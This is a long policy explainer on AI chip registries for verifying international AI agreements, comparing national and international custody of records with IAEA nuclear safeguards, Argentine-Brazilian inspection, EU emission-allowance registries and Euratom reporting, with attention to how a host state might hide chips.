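# National and International Custody of AI Chip Registry Data, and the Risk of Capture by the Host State

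## What a chip registry records and who could control it

A chip registry is a record of which AI chips exist, who has them, where they are and what became of them. AI chips are specialised processors, such as NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPUs, that data centres use to train or run AI models. They differ from gaming graphics cards mainly in how fast they can exchange data with one another, which matters because developers train the largest models on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

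Researchers have proposed a registry of this kind as a basis for international agreements on AI. States might agree to test powerful models before releasing them, or to stop training models above a certain size, and each would want a way to check whether the others had complied. But a registry of a country's chips depends on people in that country (factory staff, customs officers, data centre managers, civil servants), and a government that intended to cheat could give orders to most of them.

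Custody here means control of the authoritative records. Under *national accounting*, each state keeps the records for its own territory and reports them to an international body, much as states report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under *direct international custody*, an international body keeps the authoritative records and receives entries directly, not through the host government. Both arrangements need an international inspectorate to check the records against the chips physically present.

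As of December 2026, no international chip registry exists. In April, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Governments have begun to discuss joint rules, but so far simpler ones. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported a proposal in September for the two countries to exchange such warnings, which would not require a chip registry. Convergence Analysis, a research group, had earlier outlined a registry for the United States alone. It concluded that the US government could register chips at manufacture quite easily, since two or three American vendors sold nearly all of them, but would have to extend its export rules drastically to make foreign companies report sales to each other.

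### Why an agreement would count chips

Training a large model takes chips, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are the easiest of the three to place under controls that others can check, because they are physical objects. Ansari adds that outsiders can detect large training runs by their power use, that governments can deny buyers access to advanced chips, and that the number of operations in a training run roughly indicates what the resulting model can do.

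In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build on this with a scheme they call compute accounting. Inspectors check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. If every large block of computing power is accounted for by permitted activities, none is left for forbidden ones. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so a university with a dozen chips would not count. Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheat will target whichever check is least likely to catch it. Even a perfect audit of the known data centres achieves little if the list of chips is incomplete.

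A registry is easier to set up because few companies make AI chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, put the number of factories that can make sufficiently advanced chips at fewer than two dozen worldwide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five of these are American and one is Taiwanese, so a registry based on their reports would probably miss chips that a manufacturer in another country made and sold domestically.

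Someone also has to decide which processors the registry covers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers the US export-control category 3A090 as a starting point. When the US revised that category in October 2023, buyers who had been legally avoiding it turned to smuggling, which is indirect evidence that the new definition covered the right products. According to the paper, gaming cards could probably stay exempt as long as nobody could stockpile them unnoticed.

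A cheat might try to escape detection by spreading training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that scattered training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, which are harder to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's stock. Harack and colleagues prefer to plan for the worse case, in which scattering carries almost no penalty. If they are right to worry, the registry also needs to cover small data centres, which would make it much larger.

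### One chip from factory to scrap

The manufacturer makes the first entry, recording the chip's identifier and technical specifications. Tracking has to start slightly earlier, though, because chip factories produce wafers that other, more numerous plants cut up and package. Shavit therefore wants secure transport for the wafers and the unpackaged chips. Many chips already carry a serial number that an inspector can read both digitally and on the chip itself, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) leaves open how to add a unique physical identifier cheaply without harming the chip.

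When the chip ships, the manufacturer or a reseller reports the transfer and names the buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes also recording the declared end use and having customs officers check each shipment against the registry and seize anything undeclared. If a chip goes missing in transit, the last holder on record is responsible, which gives every company in the supply chain a reason to monitor the next one.

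Once chips are at a data centre, the operator takes over registering them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners and operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. The paper describes this as feasible in under a year, which seems reasonable because registration is mostly paperwork.

If the operator later sells the chip, someone has to replace the old owner's name in the registry with the new one. If the operator moves the chip to another building, only the location changes. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require two weeks' notice of any transfer.

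Finally, the owner reports the chip as scrapped, and ideally the plant that destroyed it confirms this. This entry may be the most tempting to fake, because nobody can inspect a chip that no longer exists. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests having inspectors and cameras monitor the destruction, or making owners store retired chips until they are too old to be useful. Shavit proposes that the international body investigate whenever an owner reports losing many chips at once.

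### What states would have to declare

Shavit's proposal centres on a *chip-owner directory*, which links each chip's unique identifier to its current owner. Owners must update it when they resell or damage a chip. The directory is mainly used to draw samples. An inspector picks a serial number from it, the owner produces that chip, and the inspector confirms its identity and checks its logs for signs of a forbidden training run. The job stays manageable because inspectors need to see only a fraction of the chips. For a world stock of ten million chips, Shavit estimated that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Both the sampling method and the estimate assume that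 the directory lists every chip.

Baker's hypothetical treaty asks for more. (Baker presents it as an illustration of what inspectors could verify with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and says explicitly that it isn't a policy suggestion.) States that joined would have these obligations:

- They would make sure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory kept certain design features, including a unique identifier.
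- They would notify an international organisation of the existence, locations, specifications and identifiers of those chips, *and of the machines that make them*, and would keep this information up to date.
- They would keep data-centre chips in production plants, data centres, storage sites and scrapping plants, or in transit between them for a limited time.

The clause about machines matters because a state that can make chips in secret does not need to steal registered ones. The clause about places makes any large store of chips outside those places a violation, whatever its owner says it is for.

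A state under such a treaty submits a declaration, a formal statement of what it has and where. A declaration is *correct* if what it lists is true, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing that belongs on it. The two are easy to confuse, and an inspectorate that confuses them will look in the wrong place.

Suppose an invented country, State A, has 1,000,000 AI chips, of which it imported 700,000 and made 300,000 at home, and it wants to keep 50,000 of them out of its chip registry. That number is plausible. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is one reason for the current American interest in checking chips' locations remotely. At the speed Shavit assumes for an H100, 50,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a little over two days, or about a week in practice, because real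 clusters run well below full speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, as Ansari notes.

Suppose State A declares all 1,000,000 chips but gives false addresses for 50,000 of them. The declaration is then incorrect, and inspectors can easily detect this by sampling. Each chip they pick at random from the list has a 5% chance of being one of the 50,000, so 59 picks give a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). State A might try to move a selected chip to its declared address before the inspector arrives, but it would have to succeed every time one of the 50,000 was picked.

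Now suppose that State A truthfully declares 950,000 chips but leaves out the other 50,000. Inspectors can check 59 chips from the list, or all of them, and they will find each one where it should be. To notice the omission, they have to start with the chips in a building and check whether those are on the list. Baker has a procedure for this, in which inspectors count the chips in a server room and compare a selection of identifiers with the declaration. It works for rooms that the inspectors can enter. If the other 50,000 chips are in an undeclared warehouse, someone must first find the warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that looking for hidden data centres may be effective only above about 50,000 chips, and that even then it is less robust than tracking the chips.

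### Writing, changing and seeing

Custody of a chip registry consists of several powers that different people can hold, although people tend to talk as if whoever has the database has the registry.

One form of control is the power to write entries, which includes the power to omit them. In all of these proposals, it belongs largely to the companies that make the chips, resell them or operate the data centres. If State A's chip factory makes 300,000 chips and reports 250,000, the registry will be missing 50,000 chips however secure the database is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a tamper-proof central registry, possibly with blockchain-based serial numbers. That may be a good idea, but it would preserve false entries as well as true ones.

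Tamper-proofing matters because someone must be able to change registry entries, since chips break and change hands, and clerks make typing errors. State A could enter all its chips honestly this year, then falsely mark 50,000 of them as scrapped next year or backdate a sale to an obscure company abroad. Detecting the change depends on whether a copy of the old version survives out of State A's reach.

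Whoever controls the registry can also decide who sees its records. A state can have honest reasons for restricting access, since a registry reveals where its data centres are. Baker accepts that governments may find this sensitive, but notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the US and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A dishonest state can also give these reasons for restricting access. If State A shows the inspectorate only national totals, inspectors cannot ask for a chip by its serial number, and exporting countries cannot compare their own sales with State A's entries.

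Under national accounting, State A's registrar could easily end up with the last two powers and a strong influence over the first. With an international record-keeper, such as the non-profit body that *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes, State A could no longer quietly edit the database, but the companies sending in the entries would still be in State A.

### When the government is the cheat

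A *host state* is any state where the chips, the record-keepers or the registry's servers are located. These may be in different countries, so a registry can have several host states, each with its own incentives to interfere. *Host-state capture* occurs when a host state uses its power over records, people or premises to get the registry contents it wants.

A company that tries to hide chips has to deceive people who don't work for it. The seller has a record of the sale, customs has a record of the import, the registrar can ask why these don't match what the company declared, and the police can eventually search the company with a warrant. The scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies heavily on this cross-checking, with national customs agencies in a leading role. But when the government is the one cheating, the registrar, customs, the police and the data centre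 operators all answer to it. It can make their records match, so checking all four provides no more assurance than checking one.

The literature recognises this problem. Baker and colleagues allow for the inspected party to be a government that directs the private companies on its territory. Shavit raises the worse possibility that a government might have several firms each lend a few chips to a forbidden training run, so that an audit of any single firm would find very little. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chip owners as one owner and sampling from their combined chips, which takes many more inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* identifies the participating states as the main attackers to defend against and acknowledges that governments may be able to get companies to falsify records. It still expects that a census of existing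 chips could reach very high coverage, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them and already have to keep export-control records. That seems plausible for an American cloud company's data centres, but it is less reassuring for a country whose chips belong to domestic firms with close ties to the state.

How much State A can falsify also depends on where a chip came from. This becomes clear if we go through the life cycle again and ask who makes each entry.

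| Entry | Imported chip (700,000) | Home-made chip (300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Foreign manufacturer | Manufacturer in State A |
| Shipped | Foreign seller, then State A's customs | Manufacturer in State A |
| Installed | Operator in State A | Operator in State A |
| Moved within the country | Owner in State A | Owner in State A |
| Scrapped | Owner and scrapping plant in State A | Owner and scrapping plant in State A |

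Someone abroad knows that each imported chip exists and went to State A. To hide 50,000 of these chips, State A would have to falsely report them as scrapped or resold, and an inspector could investigate each report. It would not have to account for domestic chips that the factory never reported. State A would therefore do best to take the 50,000 from its own production, where they make up one chip in six, provided that its own chips are good enough for its purpose.

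## How states keep nuclear accounts under international inspection

States have kept national accounts of uranium and plutonium since the early 1970s. Almost every state without nuclear weapons records the nuclear material in its territory and reports those records to the IAEA, whose inspectors check them against the material. Several governments have cheated under these rules, and enough is known about their methods to give a fair idea of what a chip registry of the same design would catch.

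### From a fuel factory to Vienna

The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's board approved it in 1971, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts. It has since been the template for the *comprehensive safeguards agreements* that states without nuclear weapons sign when they join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). These agreements cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state, not just the material in particular plants.

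When a fuel factory receives a consignment of uranium, the operator records it as a batch, with its identity, weight, composition, arrival date and origin. For accounting purposes the factory is a *material balance area*, a zone whose operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary and take stock of everything inside. If workers later move the batch between two storerooms in the same area, nobody has to tell the IAEA.

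The operator sends its entries to a national authority, which should be independent of anyone who runs or promotes nuclear power, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). The authority reports inventory changes to the IAEA in Vienna within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a consignment that arrives on 1 March may not reach the IAEA's files until 30 April. At agreed intervals, the operator must also take a full physical inventory, and the authority then has 30 days to send in the result.

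The IAEA uses these reports to build its own inventory for each state. It updates this inventory with later reports and its inspectors' findings, and every six months it sends the state a statement of how much nuclear material each area should contain. A state can correct an earlier report, but the IAEA keeps a record of every change. A state that wants to cheat therefore has to lie in the original report or file a correction that inspectors can ask about.

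### What paragraph 7 asks of each side

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, requires a state to set up and maintain a system to account for and control its nuclear material. The IAEA must be able to verify the system's findings, and its checks must include "independent measurements and observations". The template becomes binding when a state signs an agreement based on it. Article 7 of the IAEA's agreement with Iran, for instance, repeats the paragraph almost word for word.

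The document also requires the state's system to measure what each area receives, produces, ships and loses, estimate the errors in those measurements, and follow up when a shipper and a receiver report different weights. Operators keep the underlying records for at least five years. Inspectors may read those records, measure the material themselves, check the calibration of the operator's instruments and take duplicates of the operator's samples.

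With the state's agreement, inspectors may also attach seals and install cameras to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, meaning unbroken observation since the last measurement. If a seal is intact and the camera shows that nobody touched the container, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement without repeating it.

The same document limits what inspectors can do. On routine inspections, they have access only to the records and to strategic points, which are places agreed in advance. They normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants and sealed stores with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, although the IAEA may make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials along with the rest. In a state with only this agreement, the IAEA needs a special inspection to go anywhere else, and it must discuss that with the state first.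 These terms are reasonable for a government that wants to prove its honesty with little disruption, but a government that wants to cheat can also use them to work out where inspectors will not routinely look.

### Why states keep the books themselves

The practical reason for states to keep nuclear accounts is that a government, unlike the IAEA, can give orders to its nuclear operators. Only the state can license a fuel factory, set its measurement standards or punish its manager for sloppy records. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, says the basic idea is to have a national organisation lay the foundations for international safeguards wherever possible.

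States also need these accounts to protect themselves against theft. In 1973 experts met in Tokyo to advise the IAEA on national systems. They concluded that these systems were meant to prevent diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state's jurisdiction, a list that does not include the government itself. The article assigns the duty of detecting diversion under the safeguards agreement to the IAEA alone and rules out transferring it to the state.

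Political concerns also shaped the inspection rules. Baker, reviewing the history of the negotiations, finds that governments worried about industrial espionage, disruption, cost and sovereignty. Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules. The big uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and INFCIRC/153 leaves both out. Many states also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

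Owners of AI chips would probably raise most of these objections, and the espionage objection would be stronger because a data centre holds its customers' data as well as its owner's secrets. National nuclear accounting addresses that objection by keeping much of the detail within the country. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them.

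The handbook compares the arrangement to a bank, where internal auditors look for dishonest staff and external auditors check that the management isn't taking the money. The national authority corresponds to the internal auditor and the IAEA to the external one. The handbook adds that accountancy will reveal every loss only if nobody has tampered with the accounts. This condition matters a great deal here because, under host-state capture, the internal auditor works for the party responsible for the loss.

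The nuclear system's practice of reducing inspections for states with good national accounting looks risky for chips. The IAEA article explains that when a national authority continuously verifies its operators' accounts, the IAEA counts the stock less often and accepts a higher detection threshold for missing material. This saves everyone money if the state is honest. But a dishonest state with a well-run, obedient authority could qualify for the same lighter inspection, because its reports would be punctual and consistent. The IAEA can return to stricter inspection if the national system misses its targets, and it still has to make its own measurements. Even so, a chip inspectorate would be unwise to reduce its visits just because the national registrar keeps orderly records.

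Argentina and Brazil keep their nuclear accounts within the region without leaving either government to check itself. In the early 1990s, before either had joined the NPT, they signed an agreement on the exclusively peaceful use of nuclear energy, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/395. The agreement created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries.

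This arrangement is appealing because each inspector comes from the country with the most to lose if the other cheats. However, the two governments could agree to overlook each other's violations, which is a good reason to have the IAEA there too. A chip agreement could copy the arrangement by having American and Chinese inspectors check data centres in each other's countries. It would be much less convincing between a large state and a small ally that depended on it.

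### Balancing the books

Each time an operator takes stock, the national authority reports a *material balance* for the area. The IAEA handbook gives two formulas:

*Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases*

*Material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory*

State A is the invented country with a million AI chips that wants to keep 50,000 of them out of its registry. Suppose one of its data centres had 40,000 chips at its last stocktaking and has since received 5,000, shipped 2,000 and scrapped 500. The book inventory is 40,000 + 5,000 − 2,000 − 500 = 42,500. If staff now count 42,300 chips, 200 are unaccounted for.

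Such a gap is normal at a plant that handles powders or liquids, because some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. The handbook therefore treats material unaccounted for as an estimate of how much might have been available to divert, not as evidence of diversion in itself. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, which can be a serious problem at a big plant. If a plant holds 1,000 kg of plutonium and the standard error of its measurements is 0.5%, a gap has to reach about 10 kg before it clearly stands out, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA reckons is enough for a bomb.

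Chips don't have this problem because they can be counted individually, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor. Inspectors check those assemblies mostly by counting identifiable items, and the handbook expects a gap of zero. If a data centre is 200 chips short, either the chips are gone or the paperwork is wrong.

An operator that has secretly removed material can still report a gap of zero, however, because it supplies both numbers. For example, an operator might declare 500 cans of plutonium containing 2 kg each after secretly removing 20 g from every can. Its books and its stocktaking would both show 1,000 kg, so the gap would be zero even though 10 kg was missing.

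To detect small amounts missing from many cans, inspectors choose some cans at random, measure them with their own instruments and subtract each result from the operator's figure. Random errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many cans, but a real shortfall remains. If the sampled cans are on average 20 g lighter than declared, inspectors multiply that by all 500 cans and estimate that 10 kg is missing. They need a large enough sample and accurate enough instruments to distinguish a 20 g difference from measurement error. Baker explains that the IAEA combines these precise measurements with quick, rough checks of many containers, because a cheat might instead empty a few cans completely.

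Nobody can shave 1% off a chip and put it back on the rack. What inspectors need to establish is whether the chip with a given serial number is there and is genuine. Its identity also gives them information that a weight cannot:

- The registry can list *which* 200 chips are missing, so inspectors can ask when anyone last saw them and who signed for them.
- An operator can't make up the count with 200 older or cheaper chips, since their identifiers would be wrong.
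- If one of the missing chips turns up in another country, its number leads back to the site that lost it.

These advantages depend on identifiers that are hard to copy or move to another chip. Nuclear material also has the advantage of leaving traces. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and chips removed from a room leave no such trace behind.

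State A could also falsify an entry, which is easier than swapping chips. If it records 700 chips as scrapped instead of 500, the book inventory falls to 42,300, which matches the count and leaves no chips unaccounted for. Recording 4,800 arrivals instead of 5,000 has the same effect. The formula only tests whether the entries agree with one another and with the count, so someone still has to check each entry against something outside the operator's control, such as the seller's figure for the delivery or an inspector's observation of the scrapping.

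An inspectorate would also have to decide how large a gap matters. State A's million chips would fill about 24 sites of this size, and if each site lost just 200 chips a month, the total would pass 50,000 in under a year. INFCIRC/153 requires national systems to have procedures for evaluating accumulated losses of unmeasured material. A chip registry would similarly need to add up small gaps across sites and over time.

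### A draft treaty for chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has outlined a comparable system for chips. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies to any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have to move all such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The table compares the draft's main terms with the nuclear ones.

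| | Nuclear material under INFCIRC/153 | AI chips under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting starts | When material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment | At chip fabrication |
| First full list | Within 30 days after the month in which the agreement takes effect | Within 120 days |
| Updates | Within 30 days after the month of the change | At least every 90 days |
| Notice of transfers | Normally two weeks before an export is prepared for shipping; imports by the time the state takes responsibility | 14 days, for domestic and international transfers |
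| Power to hold up a transfer | None | Transfer needs approval |
| Accounting ends | When the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too diluted or irrecoverable | When there is a certificate of supervised destruction |

The MIRI draft is stricter about transfers than INFCIRC/153, which lets inspectors identify and seal an export but explicitly bars them from delaying it. Under the MIRI draft, the chips stay where they are until a technical body approves the move, except in emergencies. The draft also treats a broken chip as a working one until somebody has certified its destruction, so State A would need 200 more certificates to report 700 scrapped chips instead of 500.

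The draft's chip register is updated more slowly than nuclear accounts, although chips can do damage faster. The IAEA bases the frequency of its inspections on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, and usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. If the 50,000 chips that State A wants to hide were H100s, they could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in less than a day. A register up to 90 days old would not reveal such a run in time. The draft relies on continuous monitoring of chip use to fill that gap, which works only for chips in declared facilities.

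The draft would have monitors follow chips from the factory to the data centre. They would cover the production of logic chips and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, then testing, packaging and assembly. A factory whose output nobody can track would have to stop making AI chips. These rules would address the weakest point in State A's accounts, the 300,000 chips it makes at home. The nuclear system left a similar gap by exempting mines and ore processing.

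The two versions of this plan differ in who does the checking. In the version above, the member states monitor one another and the technical body coordinates them, which is closer to the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, a new international agency does the monitoring, more like the IAEA. The draft treaty's notes concede that governments might not trust such an agency to stay independent of its most powerful members.

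In both versions, the state itself finds its chips and submits the register. Both acknowledge that international checks on this process may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They estimate that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is much more optimistic than the threshold of about 50,000 chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If the lower figure is right, State A would have to split its 50,000 chips among at least six hidden sites.

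### Inspecting for missing chips and for extra ones

Baker names the two kinds of check that State A's false declarations required. A *diversion detection inspection* looks for registered chips that are missing from the site, and an *undeclared item inspection* looks for unregistered chips at the site.

If the operator of the data centre with 42,300 chips claimed to have 42,500, inspectors would have to ask for about 630 chips to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing 200. Checking them would take one inspector over half a year at the pace Shavit assumed, a thousand chips a year. The operator might explain away an absent chip by claiming to have shipped it the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes making sites hold every new chip for a minimum period. The idea is borrowed from the IAEA, which requires some plants to declare certain deliveries and keep them untouched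 for a set time.

To find extra chips, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its declared floor plan to find any room missing from it. Other inspectors would watch the exits so that staff couldn't move chips from one room to the next ahead of the search. IAEA inspectors already check the layouts of nuclear plants, sometimes with equipment that can detect rooms under the floor or alterations to a room.

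Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines in chip factories to record how much they produce, and checking whether each factory buys more materials than its declared output requires. Inspectors could also monitor the perimeter, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at three missile assembly plants. Teams of 30 lived near the plants and checked every vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitoring the perimeter would be harder with chips, since one van can carry thousands of them. The instruments and purchasing records seem more promising, because a factory that makes 300,000 chips and reports 250,000 would have to falsify both.

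### The record at declared and undeclared sites

Baker's 2023 review of the nuclear record found no known case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material (roughly what one bomb requires) from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted tiny amounts, far below what the system is designed to detect. Comprehensive safeguards agreements did badly at exposing undeclared facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under these agreements, and the IAEA's safeguards did not reveal the projects in time.

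Iraq was the worst of these failures. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* notes that people then began to ask whether safeguards would have detected military use of the reactor in time. Iraq went on to build a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, next to the ones they were visiting. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, by which time it had come close to producing a weapon.

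Baker collects several explanations for why the negotiators left such a gap. They seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that few countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also thought states would never accept searches of arbitrary places, and they had no good methods for such searches. Baker cautions that the experts who offer these explanations cite little evidence for them.

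After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and negotiated a supplement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare things like uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and give inspectors much wider access. But each state had to ratify the protocol separately, and many still had not when Baker wrote, 26 years after its text appeared. Even where it applies, inspectors can take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

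Documented cases show that nuclear accounting fails outside declared sites. The evidence that it works at declared sites is weaker, because it rests on an absence of known diversions. Inspections may have deterred diversion, states may have had easier routes to a bomb, or someone may have diverted material without being caught. Baker thinks it unlikely that many weapons programmes have stayed secret, because states that succeed often want others to know, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

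There is also some direct evidence about deterrence, but it is mixed. After it invaded Kuwait, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It dropped the plan because bombing, rather than inspection, had deprived it of other equipment it needed. Still, Iraq had spent years building secret facilities before it turned to the declared uranium, which suggests that it saw the safeguarded material as a last resort. Accounting also directly exposed one false declaration, when the first inspections in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had reported.

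Iran makes it risky to assume that the clean part of this record still holds in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that in June 2025, Israel and the United States struck Natanz and Fordow, the two sites where Iran had agreed to keep its operating centrifuges. After an attack like that, the accounts show only what was at the site at the last count. Until inspectors return and measure what is left, nobody can confirm that no material has gone elsewhere.

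The nuclear comparison probably understates the risk from stolen chips and overstates the risk from chips made in secret. A state that steals uranium usually has to enrich or process it in a secret plant before it has a weapon, and others might discover that plant. Stolen chips can be used in any building with enough power and cooling. But new AI chips are much harder to make in secret than enriched uranium, because so few factories can make them.

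## Records held by an international body

Under nuclear safeguards, a fuel factory reports its figures to its government, which passes them to the IAEA. Direct international custody removes the government as intermediary, and it comes in three degrees. In the weakest form, an international body holds the master record, but national officials still decide much of what goes into it. In a stronger form, companies also send their entries directly to the body. In the strongest form, the body owns or physically holds the items, so its records describe its own holdings.

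Europe uses a master record for emission allowances and direct reporting for nuclear material. Nobody has tried full international ownership on a large scale. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American advisers in 1946, made a detailed case for such ownership of plants that could make material for atomic bombs.

### One register for emission allowances

The EU requires power stations and other large emitters to hand over one tradable allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An allowance exists only as a numbered entry in a registry. Until 2012 each country ran its own registry, but the allowances traded in a single market, so a thief who broke into the weakest registry could sell the stolen allowances anywhere in the EU.

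Thieves stole carbon allowances from accounts in several European countries in the winter of 2010–11. HFW, a law firm, reports that they took 488,000 from an Austrian government account on 10 January 2011. It reports that on 18 January they took 1.3 million from the Czech registry during a bomb scare, 300,000 from a Greek cement company and a million from the Romanian account of the Swiss cement company Holcim. The total is about 3.1 million allowances, worth roughly €45 million. Eurasia Review's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* quotes a European Commission spokeswoman who put the figure at two million. Dates may explain most of the difference. The Wall Street Journal (2011) places the Holcim theft in November 2010, and without it HFW's total falls to about 2.1 million.

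The registries were slow to notice the thefts. One victim, Blackstone Global Ventures, learned it had lost 475,000 allowances only when it logged into its Czech account. By then the allowances had left the country, and the firm's broker could trace them only as far as Estonia, according to Stabroek News' *EU halts carbon market as permits feared stolen* (2011). On 19 January the Commission suspended nearly all transactions in every national registry. IISD (2011), an environmental policy institute, reported that each registry had to meet minimum requirements before resuming normal work.

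The Commission blamed lax security in the national registries, and an article on the legal news site JD Supra suggested that the thefts might shift political support towards abolishing those registries. EU law had provided for a single registry since 2009, so the thefts did not cause the change, though they probably made strict security rules easier to impose. The Union Registry, which the Commission runs, took over the national accounts in 2012. In 2015, EU auditors found that the newer security measures had helped protect the market but that more were needed, Carbon Pulse reported.

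When emissions allowances were stolen in 2011, traders wanted a central list of their numbers to avoid buying them. The European Commission had no legal power to publish one, according to ICIS Heren's *Trail of the EUAs stolen in recent hacker attacks* (2011), and traders had to rely on whatever the national registries chose to disclose. Any chip agreement would need to give the registry an explicit right to publish the identifiers of missing chips.

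This history supports a central record as a defence against theft and careless registrars. It is much weaker evidence that a central record protects against dishonest governments, because outsiders robbed these registries and no government was trying to falsify its own. National administrators also still open accounts in the Union Registry and check who the account holders are, so a government could let a shell company in. Chips are also harder to control through a register than allowances, which exist only as entries in it, because an unregistered chip still works.

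### Nuclear operators that report to Brussels

The European Commission runs the safeguards of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has the same members as the EU. The current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), apply directly to anyone who operates a nuclear installation.

Under the IAEA's standard rules, a national authority has until 30 April to report uranium that reached a fuel factory on 1 March. In a Euratom country, the factory itself must report it to the Commission by 15 April. The factory sends a report every month, even when nothing has changed. It also takes a full inventory every calendar year and sends the Commission the result within 30 days. If material may have gone missing, it must report this without delay.

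Large transfers of nuclear material into or out of Euratom, such as those of more than 1 kg of plutonium or 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, require advance notice to the Commission. Exporters must give notice at least eight working days before they pack the material, and importers at least five working days before they unpack it. The Commission may pass all this information on to the IAEA, and it does much of the work for the IAEA that a national authority does elsewhere.

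Governments still see what their operators send, because the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires operators to notify the national authorities of these communications. An honest government can use this to catch a lying company, but a dishonest one would learn which account its customs service and its other companies had to match.

The Euratom Treaty gives the European Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people that deal with nuclear material. The Commission has to consult a state only before an inspector's first assignment there, and state officials who accompany the inspector may not cause delay. If somebody opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue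 the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The state's own authorities must then make sure the inspectors get access. This works well when a company resists, but if the government is behind the refusal, the Commission has to rely on that same government to enforce the order.

The Commission can also punish operators directly, and two cases show some of what direct reporting catches. In May 1990, workers at ANF Lingen, a German fuel factory, left a pallet with three boxes of enriched uranium near some empty containers. A colleague assumed these were empty too, replaced their radioactivity labels and loaded them onto a lorry. About 147 kg of material then flew to the United States as ordinary freight. A routine radiation check at the receiving factory found it, and ANF Lingen told the Commission the next day. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted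 that this was an accident but put the company's safeguards work under outside administration for four months.

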